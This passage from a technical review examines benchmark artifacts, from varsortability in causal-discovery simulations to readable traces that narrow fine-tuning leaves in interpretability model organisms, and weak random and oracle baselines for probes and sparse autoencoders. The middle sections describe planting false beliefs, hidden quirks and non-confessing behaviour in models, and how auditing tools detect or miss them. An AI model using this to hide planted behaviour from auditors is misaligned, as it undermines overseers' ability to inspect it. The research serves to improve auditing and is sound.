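Herman and colleagues argue that varsortability is an artifact because variance should not depend on how much of a system someone chooses to model. Leaving $X_1$ out of the chain does not change the variances of $X_2$ and $X_3$, which are 3.25 and 8.31. But using the standard recipe to simulate only those two variables would give $X_2$ a variance of 1, because the graph contains no cause of it. Every real variable has causes that the model omits, so there is no reason to expect a variable to have low variance just because it comes first in the graph.

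This argument shows that the recipe has no physical basis for low variance at the start of a graph, but variance may still follow causal order in some real data. Reisach and colleagues left that question open in 2021 and said that methods should use variances if they do carry such information. Measuring variables in the same unit doesn't guarantee that they will. In their example, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances can be measured in centimeters, and the effect may still vary less than the cause.

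The few measurements on real data do not resemble the simulations. The most widely used real test, published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005, has 853 observations of 11 signaling proteins and a consensus graph with 17 arrows. In 2021, Reisach and colleagues reported a mean varsortability of 0.57 over resampled versions of this data, and in 2023 they reported 0.65, both far below the simulated average of 0.94. $R^2$-sortability was higher, at 0.82, but sorting by $R^2$ did not help much, and none of the methods in the 2023 comparison did particularly well. In the 2021 comparison, most methods did about as well on average as regression in a random order or a graph with no arrows.

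Sortability can differ widely between real systems. Herman and colleagues report that Lohse and Wahl measured it in two real time series in 2024. One recorded river flow, where the direction of the water indicates which stations influence which. The other came from a Causal Chamber, a physical apparatus in which the experimenter controls the causal relationships. The two were at opposite extremes for both varsortability and a version of $R^2$-sortability that ignores each variable's own past. Two datasets can't establish what is typical, but they show that a generator with uniformly high varsortability does not represent real systems in general. A generator that always produces 0.5 would not match either of these datasets, so a benchmark ought to include a range of values and report them.

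Recent benchmarks address the problem mainly by adding variety. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite varsortability as a reason for building *CausalArena*, which combines 1,000 conventional synthetic models with 100 based on real-world processes and 100 based on scientific equations. The ranking of methods differs between these families. They also raise a newer concern, that discovery methods which are neural networks trained on large collections of simulated graphs can unintentionally learn a generator's regularities. Ormaniec and colleagues had already seen signs of this in one such network, AVICI. Its public version was trained on standardized models and did worse on internally standardized ones. To limit the overlap between training and test data, CausalArena initially publishes only half of its generated models and keeps the rest for later evaluation.

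CausalArena also includes regression in a random order as a control, much like the random baselines used in interpretability. This control shows what a method can score without knowing the causal order, but not whether the generator has made the order easy to guess. Sorting the variables by variance and by $R^2$ tests for this, and Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting both baselines alongside the sortability of the data. For $d$ variables, the $R^2$ version needs only $2d - 1$ regressions.

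## Traces that planting leaves in interpretability testbeds

In simulated graphs, variance revealed the causal order. The usual way of generating the data produced this pattern as a side effect, methods could use it without inferring any causes, and real data need not contain it. An interpretability testbed has the same weakness if planting something in it leaves a mark that is easier to find than the planted thing itself. Researchers have documented such a mark in model organisms. Building other testbeds also introduces regularities that could have the same effect, but the evidence for this is weaker.

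### A shift that appears on any text

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on data about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this changes the model's activations even on text unrelated to that subject. They found the change by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, without using the training data.

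Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, and at each of the first five token positions $j$, it subtracts the original model's activation vector from the fine-tuned model's and averages over the passages:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - h_j^{\mathrm{base}}\big]$$

Differences that depend on a passage's content tend to cancel in the average, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the input.

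The researchers turned this shift into words in two main ways. In the first, called Patchscope, they inserted a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. In the second, *steering*, they added the vector to the model's activations at every position while it answered 20 unrelated requests. One organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

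The study covered 33 organisms built on seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Type | Number | Training |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that assert false facts, such as wrong rules for baking cakes |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad advice in one field, which makes the model misbehave in others |
| Taboo | 6 | A game in which the model gives hints about a secret word |
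| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences that pass on a love of cats |

A language model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be relevant to the training subject. To test whether this was enough to identify an organism, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents could only chat with the models, though they received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. A grader scored each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

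| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach, since for the baking organism it required naming only the subject and none of the false facts. The shift is therefore a much better guide to the subject of the training data than to exactly what the model learned. Even so, an auditor who knows the subject knows where to look, and the agents without access to the shift mostly didn't identify the subject.

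The trace is a problem because ordinary training did not leave one as strong. In the same study, broad chat training left little or nothing to read, and specialising a model for a professional domain left a weaker trace than planting did. Minder and colleagues also compared ten false-fact organisms with versions of their models from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both kinds of training. The agent did about as well as in the earlier comparison, which suggests that the last, narrow stage of training dominated the difference even though chat training is far broader.

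The trace can be read without access to activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, and it recovered baking words from the baking organism and "kitten" and "furry" from the cat organism. An organism of this kind can therefore inflate the apparent performance of any method that compares it with its original, whether or not the method uses the network's internals.

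### What the shift does for the model

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, without waiting for evidence in the text. This predicts that the shift should help on the training data and hurt elsewhere. To test the prediction, they removed the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ and put the original model's part in its place:

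$$\tilde{h}^{\mathrm{ft}} = P\,h^{\mathrm{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

On the fine-tuning data, the replacement made predictions worse in all three models the researchers tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in two models and made them slightly worse in the third, Gemma 3 1B. As a control, the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions, which were differences between pairs of activations from the original model. This had almost no effect in the first two models, but it worsened Gemma's predictions by a similar amount, so the Gemma result is hard to interpret. Overfitting explains these results well, although the researchers say the underlying mechanism remains unclear.

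The explanation also suggests mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents of false facts and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2. But mixing can also weaken the planted belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace and made the model less likely to accept the false facts. The improvement may therefore partly reflect a weaker planted belief rather than a more realistic model organism.

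### Organisms that are harder to read

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by matching organisms on how often they show the planted behaviour. They trained 61 organisms from two small models, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes for each quirk. Six used demonstrations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, added the quirk to the data from the original model's own DPO stage, to approximate how a behaviour might arise in normal training.

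The training recipe had a large effect on how easily interpretability methods found a quirk, even though nearly all the models trained to have the same quirk showed it at similar rates. No recipe consistently made quirks easiest to find, but integrated DPO was usually among those that made them hardest to find. Retraining the baking model organisms with the data in a different order changed little, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the differences.

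Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help. The clearest evidence comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons and clearly more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four. This is weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems, because Minder and colleagues measured how readable the average shift was, and an oracle may use other information. Szablewski and colleagues had too few usable steering results to compare, but readability tended to be lower after mixing under the logit lens, which translates the shift directly into tokens. Mixing may well weaken the shift but leave other signs of the planting.

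Distillation, in which a fresh model learns from an existing organism's answers, is a less demanding way to make organisms harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues used a different base model for the student, because quirks can pass between models with the same base through data that seem unrelated. Oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the original organisms and 16.3% for the students. The rate was 5.6% for students of DPO-trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original organisms pick up a signature from stylistically unnatural training data, while students learn the quirk only from another model's ordinary answers.

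Nobody knows how readable a harmful behaviour would be if it arose naturally in a large model, so a distilled organism could be too hard to read, much as some repaired causal generators reversed the clue they were meant to remove. Integrated DPO has a better claim to realism because it imitates a stage of real training, but Szablewski and colleagues tried it only on models of about a billion parameters. Their advice to test each method on organisms from several recipes is sound whichever recipe turns out to be most realistic.

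Careless planting can also hide a behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 19 organisms from the same collection and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a damaged organism can make a method look worse than it is. They also found that mixing in chat data made the organisms' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. Their own organisms, which had learned biased answers to medical questions, showed almost no readable shift even without mixing, so mixing made their reasoning more distinguishable without any benefit.

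Wang and colleagues instead recommend averaging the organism's weights with the original model's:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\mathrm{base}} + q\,W_{\mathrm{organism}}$$

In one organism, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the planted bias as frequent as before, while knowledge and reasoning style moved back towards the original. Averaging may be less effective against the activation shift. If it mainly shrinks the shift without changing its direction, Patchscope and steering could undo the reduction, since both rescale the vector before using it.

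The trace is documented for narrowly fine-tuned organisms, at least when the auditor has the original model. For AuditBench the verdict is only *possible*. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods partly because of the activation-difference results. Some of their models were trained on documents and then trained not to confess by ordinary fine-tuning. On these models, tools that use activations raised the auditing agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, where half the conversations were generic, success stayed near 34%. A readable shift would produce this pattern, but so would other things. A tool that only has the model continue varied pieces of text reached 86.6% on the same document-trained models, so these models evidently reveal their behaviour in many ways. None of the activation tools subtracted the original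 model's activations.

To check a new set of organisms, one can compute the average shift for each and see whether a grader can guess the behaviour from it. Wang and colleagues made this a routine measurement by calculating the share of decoded tokens relevant to the planted behaviour. If that share is high, a more elaborate method's success on the organism is weak evidence that the method works.

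### A toy model that fitted its own noise

In the *compressed computation* model, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, the network under study itself exploited an unintended feature of the setup. The model takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A residual connection carries the inputs past a layer of 50 neurons, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU part.

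With one neuron per input, the network could handle 50 of the 100 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring an active input gives a squared error of 1/6 on average, so the mean over all inputs would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike. It seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would be computation in superposition. That would make it a valuable testbed for methods that split a network into its mechanisms.

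Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The model stores its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, given by the rows of a fixed matrix $W_E$. These directions are nearly orthogonal but not exactly, so each input that the connection carries comes out with a little of the others mixed in. The neurons have to correct this as well, and their real target is

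$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^{\top}$$

When the researchers trained networks with mixing matrices of different sizes, the error fell as the mixing grew, up to a point, even though one would expect the extra term to make the task harder. Without mixing, the network did no better than the simple solution. To test whether mixing had only helped training find a better solution that would also work without it, the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on the clean task. Its error immediately rose to the simple solution's level or above.

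The neurons' directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of $M$, which suggests why mixing helps. Without mixing, all directions in the input matter equally, and 50 neurons can cover only half of them. Mixing makes some directions contribute more to the target than others, so the network can use its neurons for those. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the trained solution, but a network they built from the mixing matrix alone also beat the simple one.

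Here the accident makes the presumed answer wrong rather than revealing the right one. A method that did not find 100 separate ReLU computations in this network would be correct but would be scored as wrong. The check that exposed the problem was to write out the full training target, vary the unintended term, and see whether the supposed phenomenon persisted without it.

### Coordinates in compiled transformers

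In a compiled transformer, the regularity is visible in the weights. Lindner and colleagues' Tracr compiler gives each intermediate result its own coordinates in the activation vector. In the program that computes what fraction of tokens are the letter x, one coordinate marks whether the current token is an x and another holds the fraction. Someone who reported each coordinate as a feature would recover the planted features almost perfectly. This method would fail on a network in superposition, where features do not line up with coordinates.

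An equally simple shortcut exists for circuits. Sub-layers that the program does not need have weights of zero, so listing the components with non-zero weights greatly narrows the search for the circuit. Trained networks have hardly any weights that are exactly zero.

Both shortcuts follow from the construction, but whether any serious method benefits from them is unknown, so the verdict is *possible*. To test for the first, one can rotate the activation space by multiplying every matrix that writes to the activation vector by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^{\top}$ on the other side. If the network has no layer normalisation, it still computes the same function, but its features no longer lie along the coordinate axes. A method that does much worse after the rotation relied on that alignment. Rotation leaves zero matrices at zero, so it cannot test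 for the second shortcut. To test for that one, one can compare the method with a baseline that only looks for non-zero weights, or use the trained networks of InterpBench.

### Frequency and level in SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench has a regularity closer to varsortability, because it is an ordering. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of its 16,384 planted features in 128 four-level trees, with broad features at the roots and four narrower ones below each parent. A child can fire only when its parent does, just as anything that is a dog is also an animal.

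This gating forces every child to be at most as frequent as its own parent, but it doesn't constrain the relative frequencies of features in different trees. For example, one root can fire on 30% of inputs and its child on 10%, which makes the child twice as frequent as a root in another tree that fires on 5%. Natural concepts probably behave this way too, since "dog" is surely more common in text than many broad categories.

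The benchmark's design goes further. It ranks the features by intended frequency and assigns them to the trees in breadth-first order, which guarantees that no child is set to be more frequent than its parent. If the order runs across all the trees at once, the 128 most frequent features are the roots, the next 512 are their children, and so on. Frequency then reveals a feature's level in the hierarchy. (If it runs through one tree at a time, this holds only within each tree.)

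A method that favours frequent features could profit from this order. That is an inference from the design and not an experimental result, but there is a candidate. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested SAEs together, each of which has to reconstruct the activations using only the first so many latents. A small set of latents reduces the error most by representing features that fire often, which here means the broad ones. Frequent features in the benchmark also fire slightly more strongly on average, which adds to the incentive. The sizes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose for the nested SAEs resemble the sizes of the levels:

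| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the level | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Features down to and including the level | 128 | 640 | 2,688 | 10,880 |
| Latents in the nested SAE | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

Each nested SAE includes the smaller ones, so the relevant comparison is between the second and third rows. Only the first pair matches exactly, but that match means the smallest SAE has one latent for every root.

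Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores on the benchmark. They also do well on tests with real language models, which is evidence that the frequency order doesn't explain their whole lead. They mostly kept that lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing strengths, the overall firing rate and the depth of the trees, although standard SAEs had the best MCC when each feature's firing strength varied widely. But none of these changes removed the link between frequency and level. Multiplying all the frequencies by the same factor doesn't change their order, and the deeper trees still had 128 roots.

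A direct test would break the link and keep the gating:

1. Keep the planted directions, the trees and the list of frequencies, and leave the features outside the trees unchanged.
2. Give the highest frequency in the trees to a randomly chosen root. Then repeatedly give the next highest to a random feature that is either a root or the child of a feature that already has one.
3. Generate data and measure how often each feature actually fires. Siblings in the benchmark exclude one another, and its correction for this is only approximate, so actual frequencies can differ from intended ones. Adjust the overall rate until the average number of active features matches the original benchmark.
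4. Train the same SAEs with several random seeds and rank them again by MCC and F1.

If Matryoshka SAEs lose much of their lead, part of it came from the frequency order. If they keep it, the order doesn't explain their lead, though another method might still depend on it. Repeating the test with a smallest nested SAE of, say, 90 or 200 latents would show whether matching its size to the number of roots has a separate effect.

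## Random, trivial and perfect baselines

Sorting variables by variance exposed a flaw in causal discovery benchmarks because it scored well even though it infers no causes. Interpretability researchers have built several baselines on the same principle and have used them mostly to test their own metrics.

An accuracy of 0.86 is hard to interpret on its own. If a method with no access to the answer gets 0.5 and the correct answer gets 1, then 0.86 is a good score. If the uninformed method gets 0.84, the same 0.86 means very little. And if the correct answer itself gets only 0.8, something is wrong with the metric, because a method can raise its score by moving away from the truth. A benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones only between the floor, which an uninformed method reaches, and the ceiling, which the correct answer reaches. One can rescale a score $s$ accordingly:

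$$\frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

The faithfulness formula for circuits already has this form, with the fully overwritten network as the floor and the intact network as the ceiling.

Researchers use "random baseline" for several different things, which detect different problems:

| Baseline | What the experimenter does | What an unexpected score reveals |
|---|---|---|
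| Random guessing | Produces an output without using the data | If high, the metric gives credit for nothing |
| Trivial rule | Applies a simple rule that cannot do the intended work | If high, the data contain a shortcut |
| Partly randomized method | Fixes one component at random values and trains the rest | If high, the score does not depend on what that component learns |
| Randomized model | Applies the whole method to a network with random weights | If high, the score does not depend on what the network learned |
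| Oracle | Submits the correct answer | If low, the metric penalizes correct answers |

Only the oracle requires a known answer, so researchers can build one only in a testbed.

### Saliency maps of randomized networks

Saliency methods highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a network's prediction, usually pixels in an image. Researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two other tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorized over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

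The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a trivial rule that uses neither the network nor its training data. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks plausible even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

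Guided Backpropagation sets negative entries of the gradient to zero as it passes back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examined eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradient unaltered responded to random weights, which suggests that Guided Backpropagation fails to respond because it alters the gradient.

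Two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, pass or fail depending on the measure of similarity. The bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, because both methods multiply by the input and so preserve its shape. The ranking of pixels by absolute importance also stayed similar. But the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once, and the correlation between signed maps fell to zero.

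Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it, because a method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily without explaining anything about the network.

### Probes that learn random labels

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the network may represent that property, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) separated these possibilities by randomizing the labels.

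Their main example was tagging each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever that word appeared. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. The difference in accuracy between the tasks is the probe's selectivity:

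$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did barely better on the real task, at 97.3%, but it reached 92.8% on the control task and could memorize almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

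Hewitt and Liang also used a randomized model as a baseline, an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control accuracies below follow from their other two figures for the linear probe:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

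A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network, which has learned nothing from context, but it is more selective. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, and it is easy to read from the untrained network but harder to read from the second layer. The second-layer probe therefore probably relies more on something the trained network has computed.

These figures also undermine the claim that control accuracy measures only the probe, since the same probe scored between 65% and 76% depending on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) made this objection after finding that control accuracy dropped substantially under all three probing methods it compared when a random model replaced the trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had already pointed out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can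 solve the control task for every word that appears in the training data. The task therefore mainly measures how easily a probe can recognize individual words. That is useful to know when the real task can also be solved largely by recognizing words, but it is not a general baseline for probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy.

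### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomized-model test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights the models had before training. For the others, the researchers drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either for the whole model or for everything except the token embeddings.

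They scored 100 latents from each SAE by automated interpretability. A language model reads text on which a latent fires and describes what the latent responds to. The model then uses that description to judge whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens in other text. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest model, which fits earlier work that found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

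In a further control, the researchers kept the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and interpretability scores fell to near chance. A random transformer still gives each word a consistent vector, and the example latents suggest that the SAEs picked this up. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". Such latents are easy to describe, so their high scores are correct, but the scores don't show that the network has learned anything.

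Part of the explanation is that multiplying by a weight matrix turns one sparse sum of directions into another. If the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is still a sum of a few directions, with the same entries of $z$ active. Random layers may also make activations sparser than their inputs, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

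To detect a difference that the interpretability scores missed, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, within the examples that activate it most. A latent that fires on a single token has $H = 0$. In trained models, $H$ rose in later layers, and some latents had both a high $H$ and an accurate description. In random models, $H$ stayed low, and latents with a higher $H$ tended to have worse descriptions. Heap and colleagues' result is about average scores, and they say that SAEs may capture much more from trained models than from random ones.

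### Sparse autoencoders with a frozen half

An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires and how strongly, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on real language models while restricting one of these halves to random values. They used three versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent keeps a random direction and only the encoder learns.
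- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder's weights stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The researchers trained all of them, along with ordinary SAEs, on 500 million tokens of web text. The activations came from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, and the SAEs had 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively. According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on three measures:

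- **Interpretability (0.87 against 0.90)** is the accuracy with which a language model predicts, from a written description, whether a latent fires on a text.
- **Sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72)** is the accuracy of a classifier that has to detect a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single latent that best separates texts with and without it.
- **Causal editing (0.73 against 0.72)** measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

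These figures come from different baselines. For one common type of SAE, on layer 12 of Gemma, the results were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

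The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing with one latent but is far behind on editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Choosing the best baseline for each metric is a fair way to find out how high a restricted SAE can score, but no single baseline here matched the trained SAE on every metric.

"Match" is also too strong, because the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made on one-latent probing and editing, across both models and all layers. With only three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other 19 does not establish that the scores are equal.

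On Llama and the Gemma layer other than layer 12, every version of the SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on causal editing. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama had failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at exactly chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained version. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The similar scores mostly mean that editing worked badly with every SAE.

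### Random, shuffled and perfect SAEs

Chanin's 2026 audit of SAE metrics included two altered versions of a published SAE with 16,384 latents, also for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first was a random version in which nothing was learned, with a firing threshold chosen so that about as many latents were active as in the original. The second kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each latent fired at the usual times but contributed another latent's direction.

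The audit scored all three on six metrics from SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating SAEs on language models. Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with many more datasets. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents tied to one category harms only the classifier for that category. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears after switching off the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute.

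| Metric | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The random SAE scored below the trained one on all six metrics. The gap is clear on five, but on targeted probe perturbation it is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the trained SAE's score across repeated evaluations.

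Still, 0.744 is a high score for a random SAE on sparse probing. If guessing gets 0.5, the random SAE achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The test uses the correct labels to pick the five most useful latents out of 16,384, and among so many random projections some will correlate with almost any concept. Someone who saw only the 0.744 could easily mistake it for the score of a mediocre but meaningful SAE.

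Shuffling the decoder had no measurable effect on sparse probing, sae-probes or automated interpretability. These three metrics depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, so they don't measure whether the decoder directions are right.

Chanin also tested a perfect baseline on SynthSAEBench, where the correct directions are known. This oracle SAE has the first 4,096 planted directions as its decoder and outputs their exact strengths. On spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, which switches off ten latents, the oracle ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. This problem was not apparent from the trained SAEs alone, because among them the metric had a respectable rank correlation of 0.65 with MCC.

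Sparse probing has a different problem, because SAEs can score near the maximum long before they recover the planted directions. When the task was to detect a single one of those 4,096 planted features using 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The audit also included a test similar to the control task, built from planted features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to represent. A good metric should not depend on these features, but targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting had a correlation of 0.42 with MCC on features outside the SAEs' capacity and −0.03 on those within it. The test assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, so the boundary between the two groups is approximate.

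### How much a frozen SAE can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues found near-ties between trained SAEs and "random" ones, but their baselines were only partly random. Chanin found clear gaps using a baseline that was random throughout. Chanin calls the audit complementary to Korznikov and colleagues' study and does not dispute its results.

The two studies report similar results where they measure nearly the same thing. Sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, so for this metric an SAE with a frozen encoder is almost a random SAE. With five latents, Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.731 against 0.849 for the trained SAE, and Chanin's random SAE scored 0.744 against 0.858. The SAEs and datasets differed, so the close agreement is partly luck, but both studies found a gap of more than 0.1. The near-tie on probing came from the SAE with a frozen decoder, whose encoder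 was still trained. As the shuffled SAE shows, the decoder has no direct effect on this metric.

The soft-frozen decoder needs a closer look because causal editing does depend on directions. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting point sounds restrictive, but it allows a latent to move from its random start $w_0$ to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $w_0$. If $u$ is the direction of a real feature, the latent ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 is even within the range of average similarities that fully trained SAEs achieved on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has essentially no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. This rules out an exact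 match but leaves plenty of room for a partial one.

The researchers' own check with tighter limits is consistent with partial learning. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. With the same kind of random start and a fully frozen decoder, it was 0.562. The researchers emphasize how little the score fell. But most of the improvement over the frozen decoder remained under the tightest limit, which suggests that what the decoder learned in that small movement mattered. One could test this by subtracting the starting direction from each latent and checking whether the remainder resembles the directions of a fully trained SAE.

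The frozen baselines do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded, partly from a separate experiment with planted features, that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version concludes only that the metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The frozen baselines support this narrower claim, and the shuffled decoder supports it more directly. Researchers often label a latent by the text on which it fires and then steer the model with its direction, but a high interpretability score is no evidence that the label fits the direction.

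### Floors and ceilings in testbeds

Metrics that use ground truth also have floors, which can be surprisingly high. Random directions get an MCC above zero. In SynthSAEBench, with 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest planted one. With 100 random planted directions in 20 dimensions, the size of some toy superposition models, the figure is about 0.57. One-to-one matching lowers the average somewhat, but an MCC of 0.5 that would be impressive in SynthSAEBench could be close to the floor in the toy model. Scoring a set of random directions takes very little compute and would make such results comparable.

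MCC and F1 both give the SynthSAEBench oracle a perfect score by construction, so a trained SAE cannot outscore the correct answer on either metric. Documented results on the same benchmark show that this does happen for spurious correlation removal.

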